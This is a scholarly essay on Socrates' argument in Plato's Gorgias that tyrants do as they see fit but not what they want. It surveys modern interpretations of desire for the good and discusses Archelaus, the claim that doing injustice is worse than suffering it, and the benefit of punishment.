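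Socrates argues that having these things is not enough. In Jowett's translation, on the website Elpenor, he asks whether a carpenter would be any better off for having all his tools and plenty of wood if he never worked. The carpenter must use them rightly, which takes knowledge. The same is true of wealth and health, and a person who uses them wrongly is worse off than one who does not use them at all. Cleinias even agrees that a man without sense is better off being slow and dim-sighted than quick and sharp-eyed, because he will do less and so make fewer mistakes.

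Socrates concludes that these supposed goods are "greater evils than their opposites" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, Perseids) when ignorance guides them, because they are better able to serve a bad guide, and greater goods when wisdom guides them. He says they are worth nothing in themselves, and that of the things he and Cleinias have discussed, only wisdom is good and only ignorance is bad.

Socrates argues in much the same way in Plato's *Meno* (87d-89a) to show that virtue is a kind of wisdom. Good things benefit people. Whether health, strength, beauty and wealth benefit or harm people depends on whether they are used rightly. Likewise, qualities of the soul, even temperance and a quick mind, are harmful without good sense.

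Under the definition Socrates gives Polus, a thing is intermediate if it is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Brown and Shaw infer that wealth is intermediate, like sailing. The argument then applies to wealth too. The merchant does not want the voyage as such, because he makes it for the sake of wealth. Nor does he want wealth as such, because he must be seeking it for some further good.

This changes the conclusion about a merchant who succeeds. Suppose his ship comes in, and he sells the wine, buys a large house, and spends the next ten years ruining his health and fighting with his sons over the money. He did what he wanted according to the list that Polus accepted, since he sailed for wealth, which the list counts as good, and got it. But he did not according to the argument of the *Euthydemus*, because he used his wealth badly and it only harmed him.

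Brown and Shaw think this explains why Socrates expects people to fail so often. Even moderately clever people often get money and stay healthy, and tyrants tend to be good at getting money. If money and health were always good, such people would often be doing what they want.

But Socrates then needs a much stronger premise about what people aim at. It is easy to believe that the merchant aims at something he thinks good, but harder, as Brown and Shaw concede, to believe that he thinks it good under all conditions. They answer that anyone, with a little reflection, would say that he wants to live well and wants everything else on that condition. Cleinias does agree at once that everyone wants to prosper.

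Barney is more doubtful. She observes that Plato never applies the argument about right use to desire itself. When he discusses desire, people seem to be attracted to wealth, honour and high office in their own right, without first considering what these will do for their lives as a whole. The merchant, for example, would probably have said he wanted money if someone had asked him on the quay.

Wolfsdorf avoids the difficulty by leaving the conventional list of goods as it is. He thinks Socrates uses the list because most Athenians would accept it, not because he himself considers health and wealth goods on a par with wisdom. Without it, Socrates would have had to stop and prove that wisdom is the only true good, since Polus was unlikely to agree that traders go to sea for wisdom.

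On this view, the argument concerns mistakes about means. The merchant was right that wealth is good but wrong that this voyage would bring it. Socrates turns to mistakes about ends later, when he argues that doing injustice is worse than suffering it. This view fits the examples well, but it does not yet give Socrates a reply to a tyrant who kills for money and gets it.

### What Polus has conceded

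Polus has conceded only that it is possible to do as one sees fit without doing what one wants. Barney describes Socrates' conclusions as scrupulously conditional, because they depend on the act being in fact bad for the man who does it.

The single case of the ruined merchant is enough to show that a person can do what seems best to him without doing what he wants. He sailed for wealth and did not get it, so he failed by his own standard as well as by Socrates'. A tyrant could fail in the same way, for instance by executing a loyal general on a false rumour and losing the next battle.

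This weak conclusion requires only that someone acts for the sake of a good and gets something bad instead. Socrates could therefore have dropped the troublesome premises that everyone always acts for his own good and that wealth is good for everyone who has it. The equivocation does not matter either if "he does not do what he wants" means that he does not get what he acted for. But if it means that the merchant never wanted to sail at all, the objection still applies.

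To support his original claim about orators and tyrants, Socrates must still show that what they do is regularly bad for them. He later reminds Callicles that he and Polus agreed that no one does wrong because he wants to (509e), but Barney calls this recollection somewhat inaccurate. At 468e, Socrates had not yet shown that injustice is bad for the person who commits it. Polus could accept the argument so far and still believe that tyrants, like experienced merchants, usually know what they are doing.

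## What it means to want the real good without knowing it

If tyrants do not want what they do, what do they want? Plato's student Aristotle asks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (III.4) whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. His word for wish, *boulēsis*, is the noun related to *boulesthai*, the verb Socrates uses for wanting.

Whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them, either answer causes trouble. Suppose a captain of the palace guard kills the king and takes the throne because he thinks ruling will be good for him, but it is bad for him, as Socrates would expect. If people wish only for what is good, then the captain did not wish for the throne, and it is hard to say what he did wish for. If people wish for whatever seems good to them, then he did wish for the throne, but nothing is by nature an object of wish. Ruling seems good to the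 captain and bad to his brother, and neither is mistaken about what to wish for.

Aristotle accepts part of each answer. He says that the object of wish is, in truth and without qualification, the good, but that for each person it is whatever seems good to him. In a good person the two coincide. Aristotle compares him to a healthy person, who thrives on truly wholesome food and can tell sweet from bitter, while sick people need other foods and taste things differently. In the same way, good people are the measure of what is good because they see the truth in each case. Most others go wrong because pleasure seems good to them when it is not.

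On Aristotle's account, the captain did wish for the throne, though a good man would not have. This solution is sensible, but it means that the captain does what he wants, which Socrates denied of such men when he spoke to Polus. A defense of Socrates has to show that the captain wants something other than the throne, even though he would deny it.

### Two theses about desire

The two sides of Aristotle's dilemma correspond to the Reality thesis, that people desire only what is in fact good, and the Appearance thesis, that they desire what they take to be good. Barney reads the Appearance thesis as the causal claim that nobody can desire a thing without first finding it good in a broad sense, which includes finding it pleasant or honourable. The thesis does not imply that people desire everything they think good. Barney gives the example of a guest at a tyrant's banquet, who may think highly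 of fish but want no more of it by the fifteenth course.

The Appearance thesis implies that the captain may well desire to rule, because he thinks ruling is good, whereas the Reality thesis implies that he does not, whatever he says, because ruling is not good for him.

In ordinary conversation, though, one thesis seems to lead to the other. Barney observes that when someone says she wants an apple, we assume she means a real one. Likewise, the captain wants something really good, not something that merely passes for good. But suppose a hungry guest mistakes a wax apple for a real one and reaches for it. He wants a real apple, but does he want the wax one? If he does, people can desire what is not good, and the Reality thesis is false. If he does not, it is unclear why he reaches for it.

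Barney thinks that anyone who takes the Reality thesis literally has to explain how someone can want the real good without knowing it. Socrates says that the tyrant does what he sees fit, and Barney asks why "seeing fit" is not a desire when it seems to do everything a desire does. She also asks what the tyrant's desire for the real good contributes to his life if it never moves him to act. Without answers, Plato would only be decreeing that the desires he disapproves of do not count, and that everyone desires what he thinks they should.

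### Mistaking the salt for the pepper

Gerasimos Santas suggested in 1964 that a mistaken desire has two objects. In an example that Barney takes from him, a man at dinner wants pepper and reaches for the salt. Pepper is the intended object, what he would say he wanted, and salt is the actual object. A friend could fairly warn him that he does not really want the salt. Likewise, the captain's intended object is something good, and his actual object is the throne.

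This explains how someone can want the good without knowing what it is, but it does not settle whether the captain wants the throne. Kevin McTighe and Gregory Vlastos brought up Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta without knowing she was his mother. If only the intended object counts, he did not want to marry his mother. But Barney points out that in some contexts it would be correct, and informative, to say that he did. Vlastos concluded that Socrates was wrong. In his view, tyrants do desire the assassinations they carry out, because they mistake them for something good, and if Socrates had seen this, he would have had to give up his doctrine that nobody does wrong willingly.

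The captain's mistake is also much harder to correct. One taste of the food will correct the diner's mistake, but the captain's may rest on everything he believes about honour and success, and he would resist any attempt to change it.

Terry Penner denied that people want the things they mistakenly believe to be good. Wolfsdorf (2006), in *Desire for Good in Meno 77B2-78B6*, uses an example to show how Penner differs from Santas. Suppose John wants to marry an heiress, which would in fact make him happy, and he wrongly believes Mary is one. On a view like Santas', he wants to marry Mary, but on Penner's he does not, because he wants to be truly happy and marrying Mary will not make him so.

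Penner's best argument concerns parents, who usually say they want what is best for their children. They mean what is really best, not whatever they *think* is best, since only a very obtuse parent would assume the two must match. Penner asks why people should not want what is really best for themselves in the same way. He adds that Socrates counts an action's consequences as part of the action, so the killing the captain carried out was a different act from the one he wanted, which would have made him happy.

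This view answers both of Barney's questions. The captain has a standing desire for whatever is really best for him, and this desire, together with his belief that killing the king will secure it, moves him to act. Barney agrees that some desires work like this. People can want to eat at the best restaurant in Chinatown without knowing which one it is. But she thinks such desires feel different from the rest, and finds it hard to believe that all desires are like this, let alone that they are all really one desire. She also notes that in Xenophon's account Socrates prayed for what is good without specifying it, because the gods know best what is good. To her this looks like a humility that Socrates recommends, not a description of how everyone already desires things.

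Brown and Shaw raise a different problem for Penner, who holds that what the captain wants depends on what is really good and not on his own picture of it. They ask whether the same is true of what the captain thinks best. If so, he cannot even do what he thinks best, although Socrates says that he does. If not, Penner has to explain why the two attitudes differ in this way.

Chafets thinks the captain has a conditional desire *to kill the king, provided that it is good*. Astrid, the student choosing a college, has the same kind of desire. In another version of her story, she has done some research but is still very unsure when the deadline comes. As she signs the letter, someone asks what she wants, and she says that she does not know and only wants to go to the best college. Chafets thinks we can take her at her word, and that people who feel no doubt may want things in the same conditional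 way.

However, someone who wants to go on a picnic tomorrow if it is sunny does not seem frustrated in that desire when it rains, because the desire lapses. Chafets mentions that the philosophers McDaniel and Bradley hold this view of conditional desires whose conditions fail. If they are right, the captain's desire to kill the king has also lapsed, and he has not failed to get what he wanted. Chafets replies that Astrid's wider desire, to go to the best college, is still frustrated. This is a fair answer, but it means that the wider desire explains her failure. The captain's wider desire would be for the good, whatever it turns out to be, so Chafets ends up closer to Penner than he first appears.

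### Whether a mistaken desire is still a desire

In an article published in 2000, Heda Segvic suggested that Socrates understood wanting on the model of seeing. To see a lion, a person must have an impression that comes from the lion in the right way, so even a vivid dream of a lion does not count. Similarly, as Wolfsdorf reports her view, a person wants to do something, in Socrates' special sense, only if the wanting is linked to a recognition that it is good. A belief that it is good is not enough, even if the belief happens to be true. Segvic granted that this is not the everyday idea of wanting, but thought it "a notion that we occasionally grope for" and one that we need.

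Her account handles cases of luck well. It implies that the foolish tyrant who banished a man on a whim, and so escaped being poisoned, did not do what he wanted, because he had no idea what was good about the banishment. This fits Socrates' insistence that power requires intelligence. But Chafets objects that Socrates says people want something good *whenever* they act for the sake of something, not only when they recognise what is good. If people want only what they correctly recognise as good, a man who is wrong about everything wants nothing, the consequence that Aristotle found unacceptable. Wolfsdorf adds that Socrates never tells Polus that he is using "want" in a special sense.

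Callard (2017), in *Everyone Desires the Good*, keeps part of this idea. She argues that what a person desires must both be good and seem good to him. People therefore desire only some of the things they think they desire. Perhaps the captain wants to live well but does not want to rule. There are also real goods that people do not desire because they have not noticed them. Callard thinks Socrates keeps repeating that everyone desires the good to prompt people to find out which of their supposed goods are real and which real goods they have missed.

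This explains why Socrates would want to say this to a young man like Polus. It also avoids the worst of Aristotle's dilemma, provided the captain is right about something. But it doesn't explain why he killed the king if he didn't want the throne.

Barney's own answer is that he did desire it. She compares desiring to predicting. A man who forecasts rain on a day that stays dry has still made a forecast, but he has failed in his aim of saying what the weather would be. The captain likewise desires the throne, and in desiring it he is trying to get something really good. On this reading, the Reality thesis only clarifies what the desires in the Appearance thesis aim at. It does not add a second desire beside the ones people know about.

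She contrasts Plato with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that people call a thing good because they desire it. Plato thinks they desire it because they believe it is good, and that belief may be false. She finds the same thought in Plato's *Cratylus*, where Socrates connects *boulesthai* with a word for throwing at a target. She relies most on Book VI of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that many people are content with what only seems just, but nobody is content with what only seems good (505d). A man may settle for a reputation for justice, but he does so to get something he believes is really good, such as his neighbours' esteem.

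This reading explains why Socrates moves so casually from one thesis to the other. If the second only clarifies the first, he needs no further argument. But Barney admits that her reading may not be radical enough, since on it the captain does what he wants in an ordinary sense. She suggests that Socrates is describing a higher standard of free action, which the captain fails to meet. In her words, the tyrant "does not want as he wants to want". She points out that Plato cannot mean that someone who fails to meet this standard is not responsible, because the *Gorgias* ends with wrongdoers punished after death.

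Barney's reading also weakens what Socrates can say about power. A tyrant may be able to get almost everything he desires and lack only the ability to get the good those desires aim at. Socrates thinks this ability is the one most worth having, but on this reading Polus can still say, with some justification, that the tyrant does much of what he wants.

### Desires below the surface

To defend the stronger claim, some scholars argue that the captain desires the real good without noticing that he does. An older reading, which Wolfsdorf calls Neoplatonic, attributes this desire to a true self. E. R. Dodds adopted it in his 1959 commentary on the *Gorgias*, speaking of a "real man" inside each person. Charles Kahn developed a similar view, in which everyone has an unerring but largely unconscious desire for the good. He thought we could glimpse this desire when people admire Socrates without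 quite knowing why.

On this view, the captain's ordinary desires explain what he does, and his hidden desire explains why it is not what he wants. The view also fits Socrates' warning that Callicles will be at odds with himself all his life unless he can refute Socrates (482b). But Socrates says nothing to Polus about a true self or a second set of desires. Chafets complains that most of the evidence for either comes from other dialogues.

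Kamtekar (2006), in *Plato on the attribution of conative attitudes*, needs no second self to explain how people can want the good without knowing it. Socrates tells Polus that people want the good and not what they think good, but in the *Meno* he says that people desire what they think good, which is sometimes bad. Kamtekar explains the difference by comparing wanting with believing. Socrates often gets people to admit that they believed something all along, even though they first denied it. As Barney summarises her view, people can also want good things latently, and the evidence for this is less what they say they desire than whether getting it satisfies them. If the captain is still restless after ten years on the throne, that is some evidence that he wanted something else.

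In a conversation with Andy Fitch, Kamtekar distinguishes this natural desire for one's own good from the rule that people always do what they believe best. The rule, which she traces to the sophists, implies that sensible people follow their beliefs, but not that anything connects them to what is good. She thinks people do what they believe best because they want what really is good.

Her reading requires that *boulesthai* and *epithumein*, the two common verbs for desiring, name different attitudes. Barney objects that Socrates swaps them in the middle of his argument with Meno. Meno has proposed that virtue is to desire fine things and be able to get them. Socrates replies that nobody desires bad things, so the first half of the definition adds nothing. He begins with *epithumein* and ends with *boulesthai*, and Meno concedes. If the two verbs meant different things, Socrates would have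 refuted a claim Meno had not made.

Brown and Shaw also begin with belief, but they explain more exactly what makes a hidden want real. If a friend says something scornful about a colleague he has cherished for years, we might tell him that he doesn't really think that. We mean that he already has other attitudes that would lead him to take it back if he reflected. Socrates attributes wants in the same way. A person wants something if he already has desires that would make it seem best to him if he reasoned his way to coherence.

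Suppose the captain despises an uncle who betrayed a friend, and the king was the captain's own friend. He has not connected the two. If he did, he might find that he could not stand to be the king's murderer, and in that case he already wants not to be. Norman Gulley had proposed more simply that wanting is the desire a person *would* have if he knew what was good. Brown and Shaw reply that this makes wanting entirely hypothetical, whereas Socrates says that tyrants want things now. The captain, by contrast, already feels contempt for his uncle.

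Coherence alone does not guarantee that what a person wants is really good, since someone might have bad attitudes that agree with one another. Brown and Shaw answer that Socrates has found certain beliefs and desires, including the desire to live well, in everyone he has questioned. When people have other desires that conflict with these shared ones, they give up the conflicting desires. Socrates expects the same of people he has never met, and he supposes that whatever fits with the shared beliefs and desires is true.

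He does not explain why everyone shares these beliefs or why they should be true. Brown and Shaw suggest that Plato may fill the gap elsewhere with his theory of recollection, which holds that the soul learned the truth before birth. Without a theory like this, their account of wanting plausibly describes people like Polus, but the only evidence that everybody else is like them is Socrates' experience.

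### Whether Socrates means it

McTighe (1984) thought that all such theories were unnecessary. In his view, Socrates is trying to destroy Polus' confidence in his own wisdom, and so uses a premise that Polus happens to accept. Roslyn Weiss also thought that Socrates chose his argument for its effect on Polus, though she took his aim to be weaning Polus off his admiration for killing and banishing. Neither would look to this passage for Plato's theory of desire.

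Wolfsdorf takes a milder view. He thinks Socrates is trying to reach the truth, but takes a short cut by borrowing premises he doesn't believe. On this reading, "people desire good things" means only that people generally act to get the things on the conventional list that Polus accepted. Socrates' conclusion is therefore provisional until he can replace the borrowed premises with ones he believes.

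This reading has the advantage of simplicity. If the captain kills the king in order to be safe, and is never safe again, he has not achieved what he wanted, and we can say so without attributing hidden desires to him. The difficulty is that Plato so often returns to the claim that everyone desires the good. Barney finds it in the *Protagoras*, *Meno*, *Symposium*, *Republic* and the late *Philebus*, where Socrates is not trying to humble Polus. Wolfsdorf, in his article on the *Meno*, warns against assuming that Plato's Socrates holds the same view of desire in every dialogue. That warning is reasonable, and it leaves open what Socrates means in the *Gorgias*. But it is hard to believe that Plato would keep returning to a claim he regarded only as convenient.

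### A coherent Caligula

Socrates' opponents usually turn out to be confused. Sharon Street's 2009 article *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses people who have very strange values but are not confused. One is a version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula, invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts and his attitudes are perfectly consistent, yet after full reflection he still wants above all to make other people suffer. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on his own values, so she accepts that such a man would have reason to torture. She does not suggest that real people are like this.

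Caligula is a harder case than the man in Street's title, a character of Derek Parfit's who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, describes one way of understanding this man, in which his preferences change at midnight on Monday and he bitterly regrets having arranged an agonising operation for Tuesday. Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict. Socrates could appeal to that conflict in arguing with him, but would find no such conflict in Caligula.

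| Reading | Does Caligula want to torture? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Santas | He wants something good and has mistaken torture for it | Torturing is in fact bad for him |
| Penner and Rowe; Chafets | No | Torturing is in fact bad for him |
| Segvic; Callard | No | Torturing is in fact not good |
| Dodds; Kamtekar | No, he has a deeper desire for the real good | A desire that may never show itself |
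| Barney | Yes, but he misses what desire aims at | Goodness does not depend on his desires |
| Brown and Shaw | Apparently yes, if he is possible | Whether everyone shares the common fund |

Most of the readings that answer "no" depend on the claim that torturing is bad for Caligula, or at least not good for him, whatever he thinks. This may be true, but it needs an argument that doesn't start from Caligula's own attitudes, since he has none that would support it. Kamtekar's reading has the further problem that Caligula may be entirely content, whereas the captain's restlessness was some sign that he wanted something other than the throne.

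The case is most awkward for Brown and Shaw. They say that what a person wants is what would seem best to him on coherent reflection, and that it is also really good for him. But what would seem best to Caligula on coherent reflection is not really good for him, unless torture is. They can reply that no such man exists, and that Socrates' experience of people gives him grounds for thinking so. They allow that this confidence could be misplaced, since Socrates has not examined everyone. But then "everyone wants the good" is a generalisation about human beings as Socrates has found them, and does not follow from what wanting is.

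Brown and Shaw's account of the later part of the *Gorgias* makes the problem worse. They say that Socrates identifies the human good with order in the soul, which they take to be coherence among a person's attitudes, and that this is what people ultimately want. Caligula's attitudes cohere perfectly, so he would already have the good, and would also be just and temperate. Socrates could avoid this result by saying that a well-ordered soul needs more than consistency. Brown and Shaw mention that some readers take the order to be a proper relation among the soul's parts, as in the *Republic*, but think the difference hardly matters for their purposes. It does matter for Caligula, because a man's attitudes might agree with one another while the wrong part of his soul ruled.

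Barney recalls a question that Elizabeth Anscombe, a twentieth-century British philosopher, put to Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good: what is the good of its being bad? Socrates could ask the same question. Satan can answer that he keeps his liberty by defying God. Liberty is a recognisable good, and we can discuss whether defiance is the way to get it. Similarly, if Caligula says that torture gives him pleasure or a sense of mastery, Socrates can press him on whether these are worth having.

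But Caligula may say only that other people's suffering is good and that nothing else makes it good. The Appearance thesis then covers him only if it allows that anything can seem good to somebody. Barney sees that this could make the thesis empty, but replies that it still has content because it implies that Caligula is trying to get something right and may have got it wrong. Even so, the thesis gives Socrates no way to persuade him.

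### "An excuse for dictation"

In the first part of the *Gorgias*, patients refuse surgery until Gorgias talks them into it. If the surgery would cure them, several of these theories imply that they wanted it all along. A doctor who tied them down and operated could then claim to be doing only what they wanted. In his commentary, Dodds raised the worry that Socrates' idea of wanting might serve as "an excuse for dictation".

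Isaiah Berlin made the same worry famous in his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He contrasted negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, with positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He thought positive liberty became dangerous once people divided the self into a real part and an apparent one. A ruler could then ignore what citizens said they wanted and bully them in the name of their real selves. Berlin allowed that it may sometimes be right to force people to do something for their own good, but he objected to saying that they really want it and so are not being forced.

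The worry applies most obviously to Dodds' true self, because that self cannot contradict a ruler who claims to know what it wants. Penner's theory offers less support for such a claim. If a parent would be obtuse to feel sure of what is best for a child, a ruler would be no wiser to feel sure of what is best for a whole city.

Brown and Shaw reply that on their account what a person wants depends on attitudes he already has and can find in himself. Nobody can simply announce what the patients want. A claim about what they want might be false, and the way to test it is to question them, as Socrates questions Polus, and see whether they come to agree.

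This is a good reply to someone who invents wants for other people, but it does not fully answer Berlin's objection. Brown and Shaw allow that Socrates can attribute wants to people he has never met, based on his experience with others. An experienced official could do the same and might well be right, but a theory of wanting does not settle whether he may then use force.

Their view also suggests that if people ultimately want their own beliefs and desires to agree, a ruler cannot give them that by locking them up, because they have to see the conflicts for themselves. Socrates does not rely on this reply, however. He approves of some coercion, since he thinks a wrongdoer is better off punished, even one who would rather escape.

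Socrates does give rulers one reason to hesitate before saying what their subjects really want. He tells Polus that rulers themselves do not do what they want, and he thinks this is because they do not know what is good. A tyrant who cannot tell what he himself wants is poorly placed to say what everyone else wants. But this reason applies only while rulers are ignorant, and in the *Republic* Plato describes a city whose rulers know the good.

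## Why the tyrant in particular fails: injustice and ignorance of the good

Polus has now admitted that a man can do as he sees fit without doing what he wants, but that could happen to anyone who makes a mistake. To show that tyrants have the least power in their cities, Socrates also needs the premises that tyrants regularly act unjustly and that unjust acts are bad for the person who commits them, even if he gets away with them.

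Polus says that Socrates would surely envy a man who could kill, rob or imprison anyone he saw fit. Socrates asks whether he means justly or unjustly, a question that Brown and Shaw take as a hint about why tyrants fail so regularly. Polus thinks the man enviable either way. Socrates replies that someone who kills unjustly is wretched and deserves more pity than his victim. Someone who kills justly is not wretched, though Socrates does not envy him either. At 470c Socrates states the general rule that killing, banishing and confiscating are better when done justly and worse when done unjustly. Polus answers that even a child could refute him.

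### Archelaus of Macedon

Polus offers the career of Archelaus, king of Macedon, as his refutation. Jowett's introduction to Plato dates Archelaus' seizure of the throne to 413 BC. Archelaus was the son of King Perdiccas and a slave of Perdiccas' brother Alcetas, so in strict justice, Polus says, he was Alcetas' slave too. He invited Alcetas to stay, on the pretext of returning the kingdom that Perdiccas had taken from him. He got Alcetas and his son Alexander drunk, drove them away by night in a carriage and murdered them. He then threw Perdiccas' legitimate son, a boy of about seven, into a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose.

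Polus tells all this with heavy sarcasm. He says Archelaus could have been happy as a slave, but instead committed these enormous crimes and never noticed how wretched he had become. He adds that no doubt some Athenians, beginning with Socrates, would rather be any other Macedonian than Archelaus.

Socrates has never met Archelaus, so he will not say whether he is happy. He says he could not call even the king of Persia happy without knowing how educated and just he was. He claims only that Archelaus is wretched if he is unjust. But Polus has just insisted that Archelaus is unjust, so they now disagree only about whether injustice is bad for the man who commits it.

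Polus thinks he has already won because nearly everyone would agree with him. Socrates compares this to winning a lawsuit by calling more witnesses. Polus could call Nicias or the whole house of Pericles, but Socrates says the only witness he needs is Polus.

### Whether doing injustice is worse than suffering it

At 474c Polus says that suffering injustice is worse than doing it, but that doing it is more *aischron*. The word means "shameful" and also "ugly", and its opposite is *kalon*, "fine" or "beautiful". Socrates gets him to agree that people call bodies, colours, sounds, laws and studies fine because they are useful, or pleasant, or both. The argument then runs:

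1. One thing is more shameful than another because it is more painful, or worse, or both.
2. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing injustice is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both.
4. Doing injustice is not more painful, since wrongdoers do not feel more pain than their victims.
5. So doing injustice is worse than suffering it.

Socrates adds that neither Polus nor anyone else would choose what is both worse and more shameful, and Polus reluctantly agrees.

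Gregory Vlastos objected in a 1967 article that the first step, which explains what makes things shameful, doesn't specify who feels the pain. *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005), a post by Michael Pakaluk on the blog Dissoi Blogoi, explains the objection. When Socrates talks about beautiful bodies, the pleasure belongs to the people looking at them, so a shameful act should be one that is painful to see or hear about. But when he turns to injustice, he asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims. Vlastos thought that if Socrates had asked which is more painful to *witness*, the answer would have been uncertain at best. People feel resentment more readily than pity, so the sight of a villain prospering might pain them more than the sight of an innocent man suffering. Polus could then have said that this was why doing injustice is more shameful, without admitting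 that it is worse.

The story of the boy in the well shows how damaging this is. Everyone who hears it is appalled, and on Vlastos' reading their reaction would be enough to make the murder shameful, regardless of its effect on Archelaus.

It is similarly unclear for whom doing injustice is "worse". The murder was obviously bad for the boy, and perhaps for Macedon. If this is what makes it shameful, it does not follow that it was bad for Archelaus. Socrates needs it to be bad for Archelaus to claim that nobody would choose to be the murderer rather than the victim.

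Pakaluk replies to Vlastos in a later Dissoi Blogoi post, *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005). He argues that people are pained by a murder because they judge it shameful, so their pain cannot be their reason for judging it so. Plato makes a similar point in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious. Pakaluk thinks that people can recoil from an act either because it is painful or because it is bad. Since the pain in a murder falls mostly on the victim, he concludes that people must recoil more from committing murder than from suffering it because committing it is worse.

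This is a reasonable defence of the step about pain, though it fits awkwardly with the example of beautiful bodies, where Socrates does explain beauty by the onlookers' delight. The defence also does not establish whom the act is bad for. Archelaus could recoil from murder because it is bad for the victim.

In a comment on the same post, James Doyle suggests that the argument succeeds against Polus even if it is invalid. Polus wants to say that everyone would love to be a tyrant and still call injustice shameful, and Doyle thinks he cannot seriously mean both. If an act's being shameful is no reason to avoid it, calling injustice shameful is only a way of sounding respectable.

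Doyle is right that Polus' position is unstable, but Polus could resolve this either by no longer envying Archelaus or by no longer calling him shameful. Roberts, in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias*, points out that the argument seems to show only that Polus must give up one of his beliefs. Socrates nevertheless claims to have shown that doing injustice really is worse.

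Another reader of Dissoi Blogoi objected that the argument compares only the two sides of a single act. Lying to someone may be worse than hearing that lie, but that doesn't make telling a lie worse than dying on the rack. Socrates does hold that doing any injustice is worse than suffering any, and tyrants often have to choose between committing one injustice and suffering a different one. A ruler who can escape assassination by framing an innocent man needs to know whether framing him is worse than being assassinated, and the argument shows at most that it is worse than being framed.

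### Why escaping punishment is worse still

Polus makes his strongest appeal to common sense at 473c, where he imagines that the authorities catch a man plotting to become tyrant. They rack him, castrate him and burn out his eyes, make him watch his wife and children suffer, and finally crucify him or burn him in pitch. Polus asks whether this man is happier than if he had escaped, seized power and lived out his life doing whatever he liked. Socrates answers that neither man is happy, but that the one who escapes and becomes tyrant is more wretched. Polus laughs at this, and Socrates objects that laughing at a claim does not refute it.

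Socrates' argument (476a-479e) starts from the principle that a thing is affected in the same way as the agent acts on it. If someone strikes hard, the thing he strikes receives a hard blow, and if a surgeon cuts deep, the patient gets a deep cut. So if a judge punishes justly, the wrongdoer undergoes something just. Polus agrees that whatever is just is fine, and he has already agreed that whatever is fine is pleasant or beneficial. Punishment is not pleasant, so it must be beneficial.

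Socrates explains the benefit by comparing the soul with property and the body.

| Where the trouble lies | What is wrong | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Poverty | Money-making |
| Body | Disease | Medicine |
| Soul | Injustice and other vices | Justice, as the courts administer it |

Polus admits that injustice is the most shameful of these troubles. It is not the most painful, so by the earlier argument it must be the most harmful. The happiest person therefore has no vice in his soul, the next happiest gets rid of it by being punished, and the worst off keeps it. Archelaus, who has arranged never to be punished, is like a very sick man who avoids the surgeon out of a childish fear of the knife.

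This argument leaves the same gap as the last one, because punishment might be fine on account of the good it does to other people. Socrates himself describes such punishment at the end of the dialogue, in his story about the judgment of the dead (525b-d). Curable souls profit from their punishment, but those who have done such extreme wrong that nothing can cure them suffer forever as a warning to the rest. Their punishment is just, and so it should be fine, yet Socrates says that it brings them no benefit. He expects to find Archelaus among them, if what Polus says about him is true. So even if punishment would have helped Archelaus after his first crime, Socrates cannot infer this merely from its being just.

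The claim that punishment cures the soul also needs some evidence. Polus says only "quite likely" when Socrates first suggests it, and neither of them gives an example of someone who became better by being punished.

### Impunity and the weakness of tyrants

Polus is unimpressed by the man with a dagger in the marketplace because the city is certain to punish him. Tyrants escape punishment, which is a large part of why Polus admires them. Brown and Shaw argue that Socrates considers tyrants the weakest people in the city for the same reason. Most people avoid serious injustice, if only because they are afraid of being caught. Orators and tyrants can do whatever seems best to them, so they commit more injustice than anyone else. If injustice is bad for whoever commits it, they also do what they do not want more often than anyone else, and their bare power makes this easier.

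If Socrates is right, impunity therefore harms tyrants in two ways. It lets them commit crimes that other people would not dare to, and it keeps them from the punishment that might have cured them.

Socrates similarly observes that Homer's great sufferers in the underworld, Tantalus, Sisyphus and Tityus, were kings and potentates. Thersites, the ugly loudmouth of the *Iliad*, was also wicked, but he was a private person without the freedom to do as he liked, and Socrates calls him happier for it. Socrates allows exceptions. The Athenian statesman Aristides had every opportunity to do wrong and lived justly, which Socrates thinks difficult and deserving of great praise. A man like Aristides could have both bare power and Socratic power, so the claim about tyrants is a generalisation about what people usually do when they are free to act as they like.

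Socrates told Polus that tyrants do almost *nothing* they want. But a tyrant who murders three relatives may also repair a harbour, attend a festival and pay his cook, and none of these acts is unjust. On the argument from impunity alone, he could do what he wanted in all of them. To deny this, Socrates has to say that injustice spoils the rest of a man's life too, as he does when he tells Callicles that the unjust man is like an invalid who gets no good from even the most delicious food (504e-505b). His claim about tyrants therefore requires that the tyrant's soul be in a bad condition, not just that particular acts be unjust.

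### "No one does wrong willingly"

Socrates tells Callicles at 509e that he and Polus had agreed that all wrongdoers act against their will. He is combining two conclusions, that people want only what is good for them and that injustice is bad for the wrongdoer. It follows that nobody who commits an injustice is doing what he wants.

Socrates' view is that Archelaus acted "against his will" in the sense that he did not want to harm himself. The murder was neither compelled nor accidental, since Archelaus chose the wine, the carriage and the hour of night. But according to Socrates, he planned all of it to benefit himself and harmed himself instead.

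Barney treats the involuntariness of wrongdoing as a corollary of the Reality thesis, and notes that Plato repeats it emphatically in the very late *Timaeus*. Brown and Shaw go further and attribute to everyone, tyrants included, an unconditional desire to act justly. They grant that this desire is not always apparent, but point out that unjust people usually think they are acting justly. Gorgias stresses that his pupils will help their friends, and Callicles values oratory partly because it helps friends. It is harder to believe that Archelaus thought he was acting justly, since he killed his uncle, cousin and brother. But Socrates' argument does not require Archelaus to have any desire to be just. If injustice is bad for Archelaus, and he wants his own good, then he does not do what he wants.

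This is why Socrates thinks avoiding injustice takes a power or craft as well as a wish. He does not name the craft, but he has told Polus all along that orators and tyrants lack intelligence.

### What knowledge adds

Wolfsdorf distinguishes a doctor's identity knowledge, which is knowing what health is, from causal knowledge, which is knowing how to produce it. Archelaus has causal knowledge, since he knows how to get a throne about as well as anyone could. If he is ignorant of anything, it is whether a throne is worth what he did to get it.

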